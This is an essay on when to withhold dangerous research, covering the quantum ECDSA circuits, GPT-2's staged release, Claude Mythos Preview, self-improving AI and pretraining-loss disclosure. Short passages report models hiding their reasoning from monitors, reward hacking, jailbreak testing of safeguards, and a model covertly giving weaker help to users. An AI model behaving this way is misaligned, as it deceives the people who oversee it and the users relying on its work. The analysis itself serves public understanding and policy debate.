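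The attackers who could use the circuits would also be unusually capable. In *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, a mailing-list discussion from April 2026, Jeffrey Burdges argued that secrecy was pointless because a sophisticated attacker could hire people to reproduce the result. That is persuasive for a government able to build a machine with half a million qubits, but less so for a criminal who rents or steals time on someone else's machine and might have no team of specialists.

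Google's case for withholding the circuits is stronger when judged by what it could know in March. It could still release them later, but couldn't take them back once they were published. If a quantum computer capable of the attack had been months away instead of years, even a short delay might have given some users time to move their money. Google's attempt at a proof also gave other researchers a real example to learn from, as did the bugs in it.

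The delay hurt defenders, though only modestly. In the April discussion, the consultant Marin Ivezic called the proof arguably stronger than peer review for this type of claim. By June, in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, Ivezic (2026) thought that only the open circuits had let security teams use the estimates with confidence, and agreed with Gidney about publishing.

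Bischoff wrote in Scientific American, in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, that the secrecy had failed. The method did not stay secret for long, but the warning reached defenders, and nobody is known to have misused the circuits, which no machine can yet run. On this evidence, Gidney's conclusion seems right for results that many experts could soon reproduce. The case for withholding would be stronger for a method that few people could rediscover and that attackers could use immediately.

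In December 2026, a team of Google researchers that includes Gidney and Babbush published another improvement. *Quantum attacks on elliptic curve cryptography* (Khattar, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack divided among several quantum computers. The team estimates that 13 machines joined by a quantum network, or 37 joined by an ordinary one, could recover a key in about 21 seconds. That would raise the chance of intercepting a Bitcoin payment from about 61% to 96%, and make such attacks possible on Ethereum for the first time. This time the researchers explained how to divide the work as well as how much time it would save.

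## Withholding AI models: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

Nobody could use Google's circuits without a quantum computer that did not yet exist, but an AI model runs on computers that people already own or can rent. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and in 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview for the same reason.

### Why releasing a model differs from publishing a paper

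To reproduce a language model from a paper, a reader has to collect text, write the training code and pay for the computing. Someone who downloads the finished model can skip these steps, and someone who uses it through a website only has to type a request.

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. If it keeps them on its own servers, it can block dangerous requests, ban customers or withdraw the model. In 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two new models and later restored it. The suspension would have achieved little if people had already downloaded the models.

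### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2 on 14 February. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could write several coherent paragraphs on a familiar subject, though often only after a few tries. It sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

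OpenAI feared people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts. It withheld the full model, training data and training code, but published a technical paper and a small version, which was 8% of the full size according to MIT Technology Review. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that few would do so at first and that the field would use the time to discuss what to publish.

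In May, OpenAI adopted a staged release, publishing the model in steps with time between them to watch for misuse. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, it shared the larger versions with outside researchers. Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed GPT-2's articles. In one group, 72% of readers found them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had helped choose the GPT-2 samples.

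OpenAI said a later Cornell survey made it more inclined to release the full model, because readers rated that model's text only slightly more credible than the August version's (6.91 out of 10, against 6.72). But the May version had scored only 6.07. Comparing each version only with the one before it can hide a large total increase, as can judging papers one at a time.

By November OpenAI had found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but "no strong evidence of misuse". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had trained versions that wrote propaganda for four ideologies, showing that extremists could misuse the model. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see every threat. Its search also covered only the smaller versions that the public could download, so its findings were weak evidence about what people would do with the full model.

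### Grover and the Brown University copy

Before OpenAI had finished releasing GPT-2, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model designed specifically to write fake news (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019, *Defending Against Neural Fake News*). Given a headline, a date and the name of a news site, Grover wrote a matching article. When it rewrote articles from propaganda sites, readers' average rating of their trustworthiness rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3.

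Zellers and colleagues then trained several models to tell Grover's articles from real ones, using 5,000 examples of each. Grover was the best detector, with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the next best. They concluded that keeping such models private would leave defenders with little protection, especially since an attacker could build one for about $35,000, including data collection. Even so, they at first gave the largest version only to researchers who asked for it, and made it public several months later.

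Their experiments offer some support for releasing smaller models first. A detector trained on only a few articles from the largest Grover did little better than guessing. When the team added articles from a smaller version to the training data, accuracy rose to about 78%. Defenders could therefore use a smaller model to make considerable progress on detection before the strongest one was public.

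But if few articles are machine-written, most of the warnings from a detector with 92% accuracy would be false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written and the detector classifies 92% of each kind correctly. It would catch 92 machine-written articles and wrongly flag 792 genuine ones, so about nine in ten warnings would be false. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. The detector it released with the full GPT-2 caught about 95% of the model's text, and OpenAI conceded that publishing the detector would also help people evade it.

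By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had reproduced GPT-2, but none had published a full-size copy. Before OpenAI's final release, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, trained their own full-size version and put the weights online. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues wrote that neither student had worked on language models before, and valued the computing at about $50,000.

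The students wanted to show that OpenAI's delay could not stop a determined attacker. Their copy is good evidence that a government could have made one, but weaker evidence that an ordinary spammer could have, because Google gave the students the computing power. They also adapted code that Grover's developers had published. Each release made the next copy easier, so OpenAI could control only part of the delay.

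The copy also helped other researchers. To make it, the students had to rebuild the training data that OpenAI was withholding. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that people were still downloading this dataset almost 500,000 times a month.

### Arguments from computer security

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that the reaction from academics who worked on language was largely negative. Many said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get into the news. Nolan (2025) recalls in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that OpenAI had strengthened that suspicion by letting selected news outlets try a demonstration.

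OpenAI had described its decision as "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, and its critics took arguments from the same field. Shevlane and Dafoe describe how Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected to the delay because he thought such models were harmless. When his own team published one, he said that they were dangerous after all, and that defenders needed access to them for that reason. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that publishers of software flaws often waited only about a month, while OpenAI was taking many. (The deadlines at CERT/CC and Project Zero were longer than that.)

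The comparison with software vulnerabilities fails on the most important point, because fake news exploits readers' trust, which cannot be patched like software. Detecting generated text was the nearest substitute for a patch, but it was not reliable enough to use alone. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that openness probably does less for security in AI than in software, though they did not claim that GPT-2 was too dangerous to publish.

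### GPT-2 in hindsight

GPT-2 itself soon stopped being a serious concern. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) put the cost of training a similar model at around $20 and quoted Jack Clark, who had helped write the 2019 announcement and later worked at Anthropic. Clark thought that well-founded forecasts of AI risks would eventually come true, but that forecasters had a poor record of predicting their timing, scale and severity. He saw this as a serious problem for anyone using such forecasts to justify present restrictions.

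In 2025 OpenAI described its treatment of GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution". It attributed this caution to an assumption that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden leap, which had led its staff to treat weak systems as practice for dangerous ones. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, disputed this. He said that the company had released the model gradually and shared what it learned at each step, the same approach it claimed to take in 2025, and that nobody had based the decision on the assumption of a sudden leap.

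The 2019 announcement supports Brundage's account of the motive, since it discusses spam and fake news and does not mention a leap to human-level AI. It is harder to say whether the caution was excessive, because nobody can count the misuse that the delay prevented, if any. Brundage was more worried that OpenAI would in future demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before holding anything back.

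### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic had more evidence when it made a similar decision seven years later. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, announced that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. This ability came from the model's general skill at writing code and working independently, not from training only for hacking.

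Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic described a few flaws that developers had already patched. For many others, it published only digital fingerprints of the details, which would let it show later that it had known about them.

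Anthropic expected other developers to produce similar models soon, so it wanted to give defenders a head start. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join.

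### How large the advance was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence that June. It separated two skills an attacker needs, finding a flaw and developing a way to take advantage of it (an exploit). It combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit development, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

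Some sceptics had said that GPT-5.5 did as well as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI traced much of the confusion to an earlier internal version of Mythos Preview, which had scored about the same as GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic's partners received was much better. Several of the older tests had also become too easy to show the difference between the two models.

The advance in finding flaws is less certain. In May, 21 large organisations published serious flaws at a rate 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic's partners were also spending far more on the search. Earlier models might have found many of these flaws with the same spending. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and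 better judgement about which flaws were serious.

The British government's AI Security Institute also tested the model, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. However, Quinn, a reporter for the news site Digit, noted that the institute could not tell whether the model could break into well-defended systems. The simulated networks were vulnerable, so success on them shows only that the model can carry out a long attack.

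### What defenders fixed, and how soon rivals caught up

Anthropic reported that by 22 May its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. It did not say how many they had fixed, but some partners had made rapid progress. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The security company Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release.

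Volunteers who maintain open-source software could not work as fast. Anthropic had told them about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75, or 14%. Many of the reports were recent, and a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. A longer head start would have helped them more than a better tool for finding flaws.

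The length of the head start is uncertain. Epoch AI's central estimate is that a leading model following the earlier trend would have matched Mythos Preview at developing exploits by about November 2026, with a confidence interval from July 2026 to May 2027. In June, GPT-5.5 was still well behind.

The security start-up AISLE claimed that open-weight models, even some small ones, could already recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had chosen as examples. Recognising a flaw is only part of an attack, so this does not show that anyone could download the equivalent of Mythos Preview. But it suggests that withholding the model did more to stop people from getting working exploits cheaply than to keep flaws hidden.

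### A public version with safeguards

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Separate AI systems check each request for signs of hacking, dangerous biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival. They send suspicious requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user they have done so. Vetted security organisations could use Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the hacking safeguards.

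Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak, one that would work on almost any request, and failed. The AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a much shorter test. Anthropic admitted that a perfect defence was probably impossible, and aimed to make any jailbreak slow and expensive enough that the company would notice it before many people used it.

It also admitted that the safeguards were too broad. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but most requests about biology or chemistry went to the weaker model. The average across all customers is therefore a poor measure of how the safeguards affect a biologist, who might need the stronger model for most of a day's work.

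### Objections to restricted access

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy think tank IAPS, described Project Glasswing as limiting the model to "a few major technology companies". That understates the number of participants, but large firms did dominate the list of launch partners. They could repair their own products while smaller competitors waited. Anthropic defended this by arguing that flaws in these companies' software endanger billions of people, including the smaller firms' customers. Anthropic also let open-source maintainers apply for access.

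The choice of partners makes sense for protecting the most people quickly, but it gives less help to organisations that write their own software or cannot promptly install other companies' patches. Some of them could use Claude Security, a tool based on a weaker public model. The tool helped its users patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Restricted access is a particular problem for universities. In October 2026 Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access for security professionals, who apply for the level that suits their work. A lecturer who also tests systems professionally might qualify, but a class of students would find it much harder. Fable 5's safeguards also apply to the kind of offensive exercises that many hacking courses now set. These limits matter little to beginners, who can learn known attacks with older models and ordinary tools, but they matter more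 to advanced students, who will have to defend against the best models.

Researchers who study the models also depend on the company they want to examine to give them access. Anthropic supported two academic tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, on which Mythos Preview had the highest scores. It also planned to give a small number of researchers from various organisations access to a version without the biology safeguards. Both arrangements help researchers whom Anthropic selects more than critics it does not want to help, which is one reason to prefer an independent gatekeeper like the one that holds Microsoft's data on DNA screening.

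CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026), a notice from a research centre at Georgetown University, raises the question of who should govern access as more companies restrict their best models. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best host for projects like Glasswing. Until one exists, Anthropic both sells the model and decides who may use it fully.

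Critics also repeated the complaint about publicity. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted a critic who distrusted claims about a powerful model that outsiders could not test. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, called the reaction "drama" and said that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had made a video about the model's dangers, later put himself at "50/50" on whether people had exaggerated its abilities, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

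Anthropic gained attention by announcing that its model was too dangerous to sell widely, but that does not make the claim false. Epoch AI's review found a real advance in exploit development, so the charge of hype is strongest against the claims about finding flaws.

### Models that may never be released

By November 2026, many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *AI employees sound alarm*. She had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. Some wanted to keep future models inside the companies, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

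Besides misuse by customers, these employees feared that people could not control the models, which sometimes hid their reasoning from the researchers monitoring them. Keeping such a model private would not solve that problem, because unreleased models had already caused serious incidents, including a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

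Private models also give their owners abilities that nobody else has. If companies stop releasing their best models, outsiders may still receive some of the results but will have less opportunity to study how the models behave.

### GPT-2 and Mythos Preview compared

The evidence of danger was much stronger in 2026. OpenAI had samples of text and a list of possible misuses, while Anthropic had working attacks on real software, some of which outsiders could check against published patches. This makes Anthropic's decision easier to defend, but it does not mean that OpenAI was wrong to pause, because a developer that waits for proof of misuse may get it only after releasing a model it cannot take back.

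OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for almost nine months, then released the weights publicly. Anthropic offered the public a model comparable to Claude Mythos Preview after nine weeks, but it kept the weights and was still vetting people for access to the model's full hacking abilities in October. Anthropic's delay was shorter than OpenAI's for most customers but longer for anyone who needed the restricted abilities. Anthropic could also correct a mistake by changing the safeguards, which OpenAI could not do after releasing the weights in November 2019.

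Defenders gained more from the delayed release of Mythos Preview than from that of GPT-2. Researchers did useful work on persuasion and detection in the months before GPT-2's full release, but readers remained almost as easy to deceive. Mozilla and other partners used their early access to Mythos Preview to remove flaws permanently, so their software would be safer even after rival developers built comparable models. But the delay was too short for many open-source maintainers, who had learned about hundreds of serious flaws and had not yet had time to fix them.

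## Publishing and teaching research on self-improving AI

Anthropic could limit misuse of Mythos Preview by choosing who used it, and its partners could patch the flaws it found. Neither approach works as well for research on self-improving AI, because careful people with good intentions might cause the harm and might have no chance to correct it.

### How self-improving AI could cause harm

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. AI already does some of this work. In a video for investors, Anthropic described adapting Claude to run on a new make of chip (transcribed in Willison, 2026). This used to take dozens of engineers months. In 2026 Mythos did it for AMD's chips in three days, with almost no human help.

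In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good suggested that self-improvement in machines could lead to an "intelligence explosion". As the magazine Foom explains, it should be much easier for a machine made of source code to modify itself than for an animal made of cells, and each improvement could help the machine find the next. An explosion depends on AI systems getting better at finding improvements faster than improvements get harder to find.

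Suppose the first doubling of an AI system's research ability takes 12 months. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, any number of them fit into 24 months (12 + 6 + 3 and so on), until something such as a chip shortage slows progress. If each takes twice as long as the one before, the fourth alone takes eight years.

A leaked exploit does harm when someone uses it against a target, and it stops working once the target has a patch. A method of self-improvement could do harm when its own inventors use it. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* describes a point of no return, after which people could not regain control of AI systems. Researchers have also worried that a system could become far better at solving problems without keeping the values its developers intended.

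A published method might also speed up many laboratories at once, leaving each less time to test its systems before a rival overtakes it. The first group with a far more capable system could deliberately misuse it to gain power over everyone else. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework compares attackers with defenders, but here one laboratory can be both, because the same paper may help it build a system it cannot control and learn how to control one.

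### The ICLR workshop

On 26 April 2026 the machine-learning conference ICLR hosted a workshop in Rio de Janeiro on recursive self-improvement. Foom described it as the first formal workshop explicitly focused on the subject, and the organisers expected more than 500 people. The organisers worked at universities and at companies including ByteDance, Tencent and Meta. Tencent and Meta were also the sponsors.

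In the call for papers on ICLR's workshop site, the organisers wrote that self-improvement was "no longer a speculative vision" and was becoming a practical engineering problem. They listed six topics: what changes in a system, when it changes, how it changes, where the system operates, safety, and evaluation. Their examples of safety problems were long-term stability and the risk that an update makes a system worse. Both are useful to study, but they are narrower than the fear of losing control of such systems. A shorter summary on ICLR's main site listed five topics and left out safety, though it did mention governing self-improving systems.

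Authors had to disclose their funding and any AI-generated material, but the submission instructions did not ask them to discuss possible harms. The workshop also had less power over dangerous work than the security conferences do. Its papers did not count as formal publications, so a rejected author would have lost little by posting the work elsewhere.

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, objected before the workshop. He told Foom, "it's completely wild and crazy that this is happening, it's unconscionable." He thought researchers were treating the subject like an obscure mathematical puzzle, and that this showed how little the field cared about its effects on society.

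Mingchen Zhuge, the workshop's main contact, agreed that the organisers could have made the emphasis on safety clearer. But he thought self-improvement was at an early stage and wanted to encourage a broad range of methods. He added that research on the safety of self-improvement would be "very welcome", and that he expected researchers to have their own reasons for doing it.

The workshop accepted 110 papers, but only a handful were mainly about safety, judging by their titles in ICLR's *Accepted Papers*. One was *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, about systems that raise their scores without properly doing the task. Another, *TamperBench*, tests how well a model's safeguards survive further training. The organisers did not say how many safety papers they received, so it is unclear whether researchers submitted few or reviewers rejected many.

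The list also partly supports Zhuge's defence. Many of the papers were about improving a system at one task, such as controlling a robot, designing slides for academic talks or turning charts into code. A robot that learns from its own mistakes improves itself without designing a better AI system. A few papers came closer to what Krueger feared. One in ICLR's *Oral Session II* (2026) was about whether AI agents could automate post-training, the later stage of training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant.

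Zhuge's point about the early stage is a good reason to think that any single paper did little harm, but it does not settle the dispute. Researchers can set customs more easily while a field is small, before careers and companies depend on publishing. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to judge a whole family of methods also applies here. By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it was approaching recursive self-improvement.

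### Jeff Clune's reasons for doing the research

Jeff Clune, a professor at the University of British Columbia and co-founder of the company Recursive Superintelligence, was one of the invited speakers. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he wrote that he had lost sleep over the question for more than a decade, and he gave three reasons for continuing.

His first reason is that the benefits should outweigh the risks. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure diseases such as leukaemia and Alzheimer's, relieve poverty and provide almost free personal education. Clune did not estimate the chance of disaster, but the best answer to him does not depend on that chance being high, because society can choose when to build such a system as well as whether to build it. Suppose the system would bring 100 equally good years and a mistake would lose all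 of them. Waiting a year would lose one of those years, so it is worthwhile if another year of safety work lowers the chance of that mistake by more than about one percentage point.

That calculation depends on uncertain assumptions. Researchers might learn little during the year, and the delay would harm people who are dying now. The calculation also assumes that everybody waits, which Clune doubts.

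His second reason is that humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should be among those working on it. Anthropic disagreed in a blog post quoted by Stuff, writing that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. Believing that self-improving AI is inevitable can also help bring it about. If every capable researcher joins in because others will, the technology arrives sooner than any of them wanted. Shevlane and Dafoe warn about the same reasoning among researchers who publish to avoid being overtaken.

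Even if Clune is right that someone will eventually build self-improving AI, when it is built and how much humans supervise it are still open. The claim is therefore a stronger reason to work on safety than to found another company, which adds a competitor to the race. Clune could reply that people at the front of a field have more influence over how it develops. That may be true, but Recursive Superintelligence would have to show it by accepting delays that a less careful company would not.

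Third, Clune argues that self-improving methods can make AI safer. He and colleagues have used related methods to automatically find unexpected abilities and failures in advanced models. One of these methods, Rainbow Teaming, generates many different hostile prompts, which developers can then train a model to resist. People could not do this by hand for systems that change every few weeks, so some automation is probably necessary.

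But researchers can build a tool that tests other models without building a system that redesigns itself. It is also difficult to keep safety findings from improving capabilities. *2018 Update Our New Research Directions* (Soares, 2018), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, explains this difficulty with two comparisons. Some discoveries are like interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors and so makes answers more trustworthy without making computers faster. Others are like probability theory, which cannot recognise a cat in a photograph but helped researchers invent the systems that can.

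Soares was writing about theories of how to make AI do what people intend, but Clune's tools raise a similar problem, since a developer can also use a list of a model's failures to decide what to improve. Clune's third reason is a good reason to publish the testing tools, but a much weaker one for publishing the methods by which AI systems improve themselves.

### What universities teach

In autumn 2025, Stanford ran CS329A, a graduate seminar on self-improving AI agents (Stanford, 2025). The students learned how to get better answers from a model by giving it more computing time, how to check those answers automatically, and how to train a model on the results. One class covered agents that evolve by rewriting themselves. Students also had to complete original research in teams of two to four, and the course gave them free use of commercial models for this work. Three of the guest lecturers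 came from Google DeepMind.

None of the 20 classes had safety in its title. The course covered constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and the classes on verification and evaluation could also have dealt with safety. Lecturers may have discussed loss of control, the main danger of self-improving AI, without listing it in the timetable. But students could see that the timetable included a whole session on robotics and no session on loss of control.

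Stanford limited enrolment in CS329A, its course on self-improving AI agents, according to Evolving AI's *Stanford CS329A Self Improving AI Agents Lecture by Lecture*, a guide by an outside organisation. Students needed to know Python and how to build software on a language model, and to have studied either machine learning systems or deep learning for language. Stanford did not allow auditing. Nine of the lectures, about ten hours in all, are now free on YouTube. The limits probably had more to do with staff time than danger, since Stanford would be unlikely to have put the lectures online if it were worried about their content.

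Other courses cover the subject as one topic among several. The final part of Stanford's *Agentic AI Program* reviews four papers on self-improving agents, and students need only Python and a basic understanding of machine learning and language models. In autumn 2025, UC Berkeley's *Disrupting Systems Research with AI* had a week on AI that designs AI systems. Its reading list included the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps the versions that do well in tests.

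These courses have nothing like the locked laboratory at Calgary or the vetting at Tulsa. Vetting would not suit them well, because the students most likely to contribute to a disaster may be talented, well-meaning people who go on to work at a leading AI company. A sandbox, which confines a program to one part of a computer, is sensible for an agent that runs code it has written. It protects the university during the project but has no effect on what graduates later build with far more computing power.

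Ethics teaching would transfer best because students take their judgement with them, which is why Sullins valued it in malware courses. A course could ask each team to explain how its method might behave in a much more capable system and when the team would stop using it. This would take little effort and restrict nobody's access. Trabelsi used network logs to show that hacking students misused their skills, but nobody has comparable evidence about courses on self-improving AI. Any harm might come years later, from a laboratory where hundreds of other people also worked, so it would be hard to trace to a course.

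A student project also adds little to what a large company already knows. The lectures are based mainly on published papers, and the companies increasingly keep their most valuable methods to themselves.

### Publishing results without methods

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). AI companies normally keep these figures private. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.

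A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. If it assigns probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p. The model's log-perplexity is its average loss over all tokens. A model that assigned every correct token a probability of one half would score −ln ½, or about 0.69, and a perfect model, which assigned each a probability of 1, would score 0.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had tested 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on code from its own software. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a new model assigned to the correct token rose by about 2% a year at first, then by about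 17% a year.

Pachocki admitted that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that companies would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. Like Google's announcement of the quantum attack, the release gave the result, a sudden improvement in OpenAI's pretraining, without the method.

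Outsiders could not check the figures because the test text was private. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that OpenAI had admitted it used little test text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape came from OpenAI's measurement method. Mowshowitz doubted Ord's explanation, thanked OpenAI for publishing despite real drawbacks for the company, and called on Anthropic and Google to do the same.

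Four days later, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, saying that he was responding to Pachocki "in kind". One company's disclosure therefore prompted another, at least for a measure that reveals no technique.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most advanced of their time, took fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and outsiders had typically guessed too high. The export rule that the Trump administration abandoned in 2025 would have applied only to models above that figure, so it would not have covered most of these Claude models. If Kaplan is right, knowledge of training methods may now matter as much as access to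 chips, and it is much easier to copy.

Comparing the two companies is difficult. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, with a total loss of 12. If one splits it into 10 tokens and the other into 15, their average losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8, so the second looks better. Anthropic would therefore reach a limit on loss per token sooner than OpenAI. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but the companies would still need to use the same test text, and a public text could end up in the training data.

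Kaplan noted that pretraining loss also doesn't reflect later training, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Mowshowitz observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still make its models far more capable.

Other measures track self-improvement more directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee its agents and how the company divides its computing power. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) asked companies for data on how the value of a new algorithm changes with model size. In his hypothetical example, a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and 4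 in one 100,000 times larger. If many discoveries are like that, AI researchers running small experiments would struggle to find the next one, and explosive progress would take longer to arrive. Davidson guessed that this effect was small, but only the companies have the data to test that.

### Commercial secrecy and safety

Anthropic gave investors a commercial reason for keeping its methods private. In the video that Willison transcribed, the section on computing with co-founder Tom Brown describes "compute multipliers", discoveries that let a company train an equally good model with less computing. With a multiplier of 4, a company can use 25 units of computing to train a model that would have taken 100, or use all 100 to train one that would have taken 400. The gains multiply, so multipliers of 4 and 2 together give 8. Anthropic said rivals would find this advantage hard to copy, and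 it expected Claude eventually to find new multipliers by itself.

Anthropic has also withheld information for a reason that sounds more like safety. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

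Both motives fit that explanation, since speeding up competitors could make the race more dangerous and would also lose Anthropic customers. The arrangement showed that a company can hide its methods from rivals without hiding them from everyone. But METR said that much of the withheld evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. That uncertainty makes it more important for readers to see the evidence themselves.

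Anthropic went further when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. It disclosed in the technical documentation that the model would deliberately give less effective help with building frontier language models, including pretraining and chip design, without telling the user. Users did get a notice when the safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology triggered. Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It justified them by citing recent models' ability to speed up their own development, but reversed the policy after researchers protested.

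The secrecy made the policy especially hard to defend, because a researcher whose model secretly gives poor advice may spend weeks on a failed experiment or publish a wrong result. A biologist whose request goes to a weaker model, by contrast, knows to look for help elsewhere.

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison quotes, proposed a way to tell the motives apart. If a company with the best model wanted to slow down self-improvement, it would stop using that model for its own frontier research and let everyone else use it. Anthropic was doing the opposite, which advanced the frontier and increased its own power. Howard does not want to slow self-improvement, so he was testing Anthropic's consistency. Under his proposal, competitors could use the best model to overtake the company and advance the frontier themselves. But the underlying test is a good one, because a restriction is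 more likely to be about safety if it also applies to the company that imposes it.

By that test, Pachocki's and Kaplan's disclosures are better evidence of concern for safety than Anthropic's redactions, because the disclosures gave something to competitors. Kaplan wrote that the world must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet shown that it would accept a limit that stopped its own research while a rival continued.

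### MIRI's policy of nondisclosure

MIRI stopped publishing most of its research in 2018, although it had little commercial reason for secrecy. Under its "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, results stayed inside the organisation unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. Computer security conferences, by contrast, require authors to release their code unless they can justify withholding it.

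MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about what it would mean to direct a very capable AI system towards a chosen goal. Soares explained that such insights, like probability theory, might have uses in AI capabilities that nobody could foresee for years. That called for delaying publication, possibly for a very long time. Researchers who worried about this also avoided whole lines of thought. They reported that they could think more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the ideas would stay private.

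Some of the reasons had nothing to do with danger. MIRI wanted its staff to spend their time doing research rather than explaining half-formed ideas, which Soares thought few outsiders would find useful. He compared these ideas to the physicist Michael Faraday's notebooks, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations.

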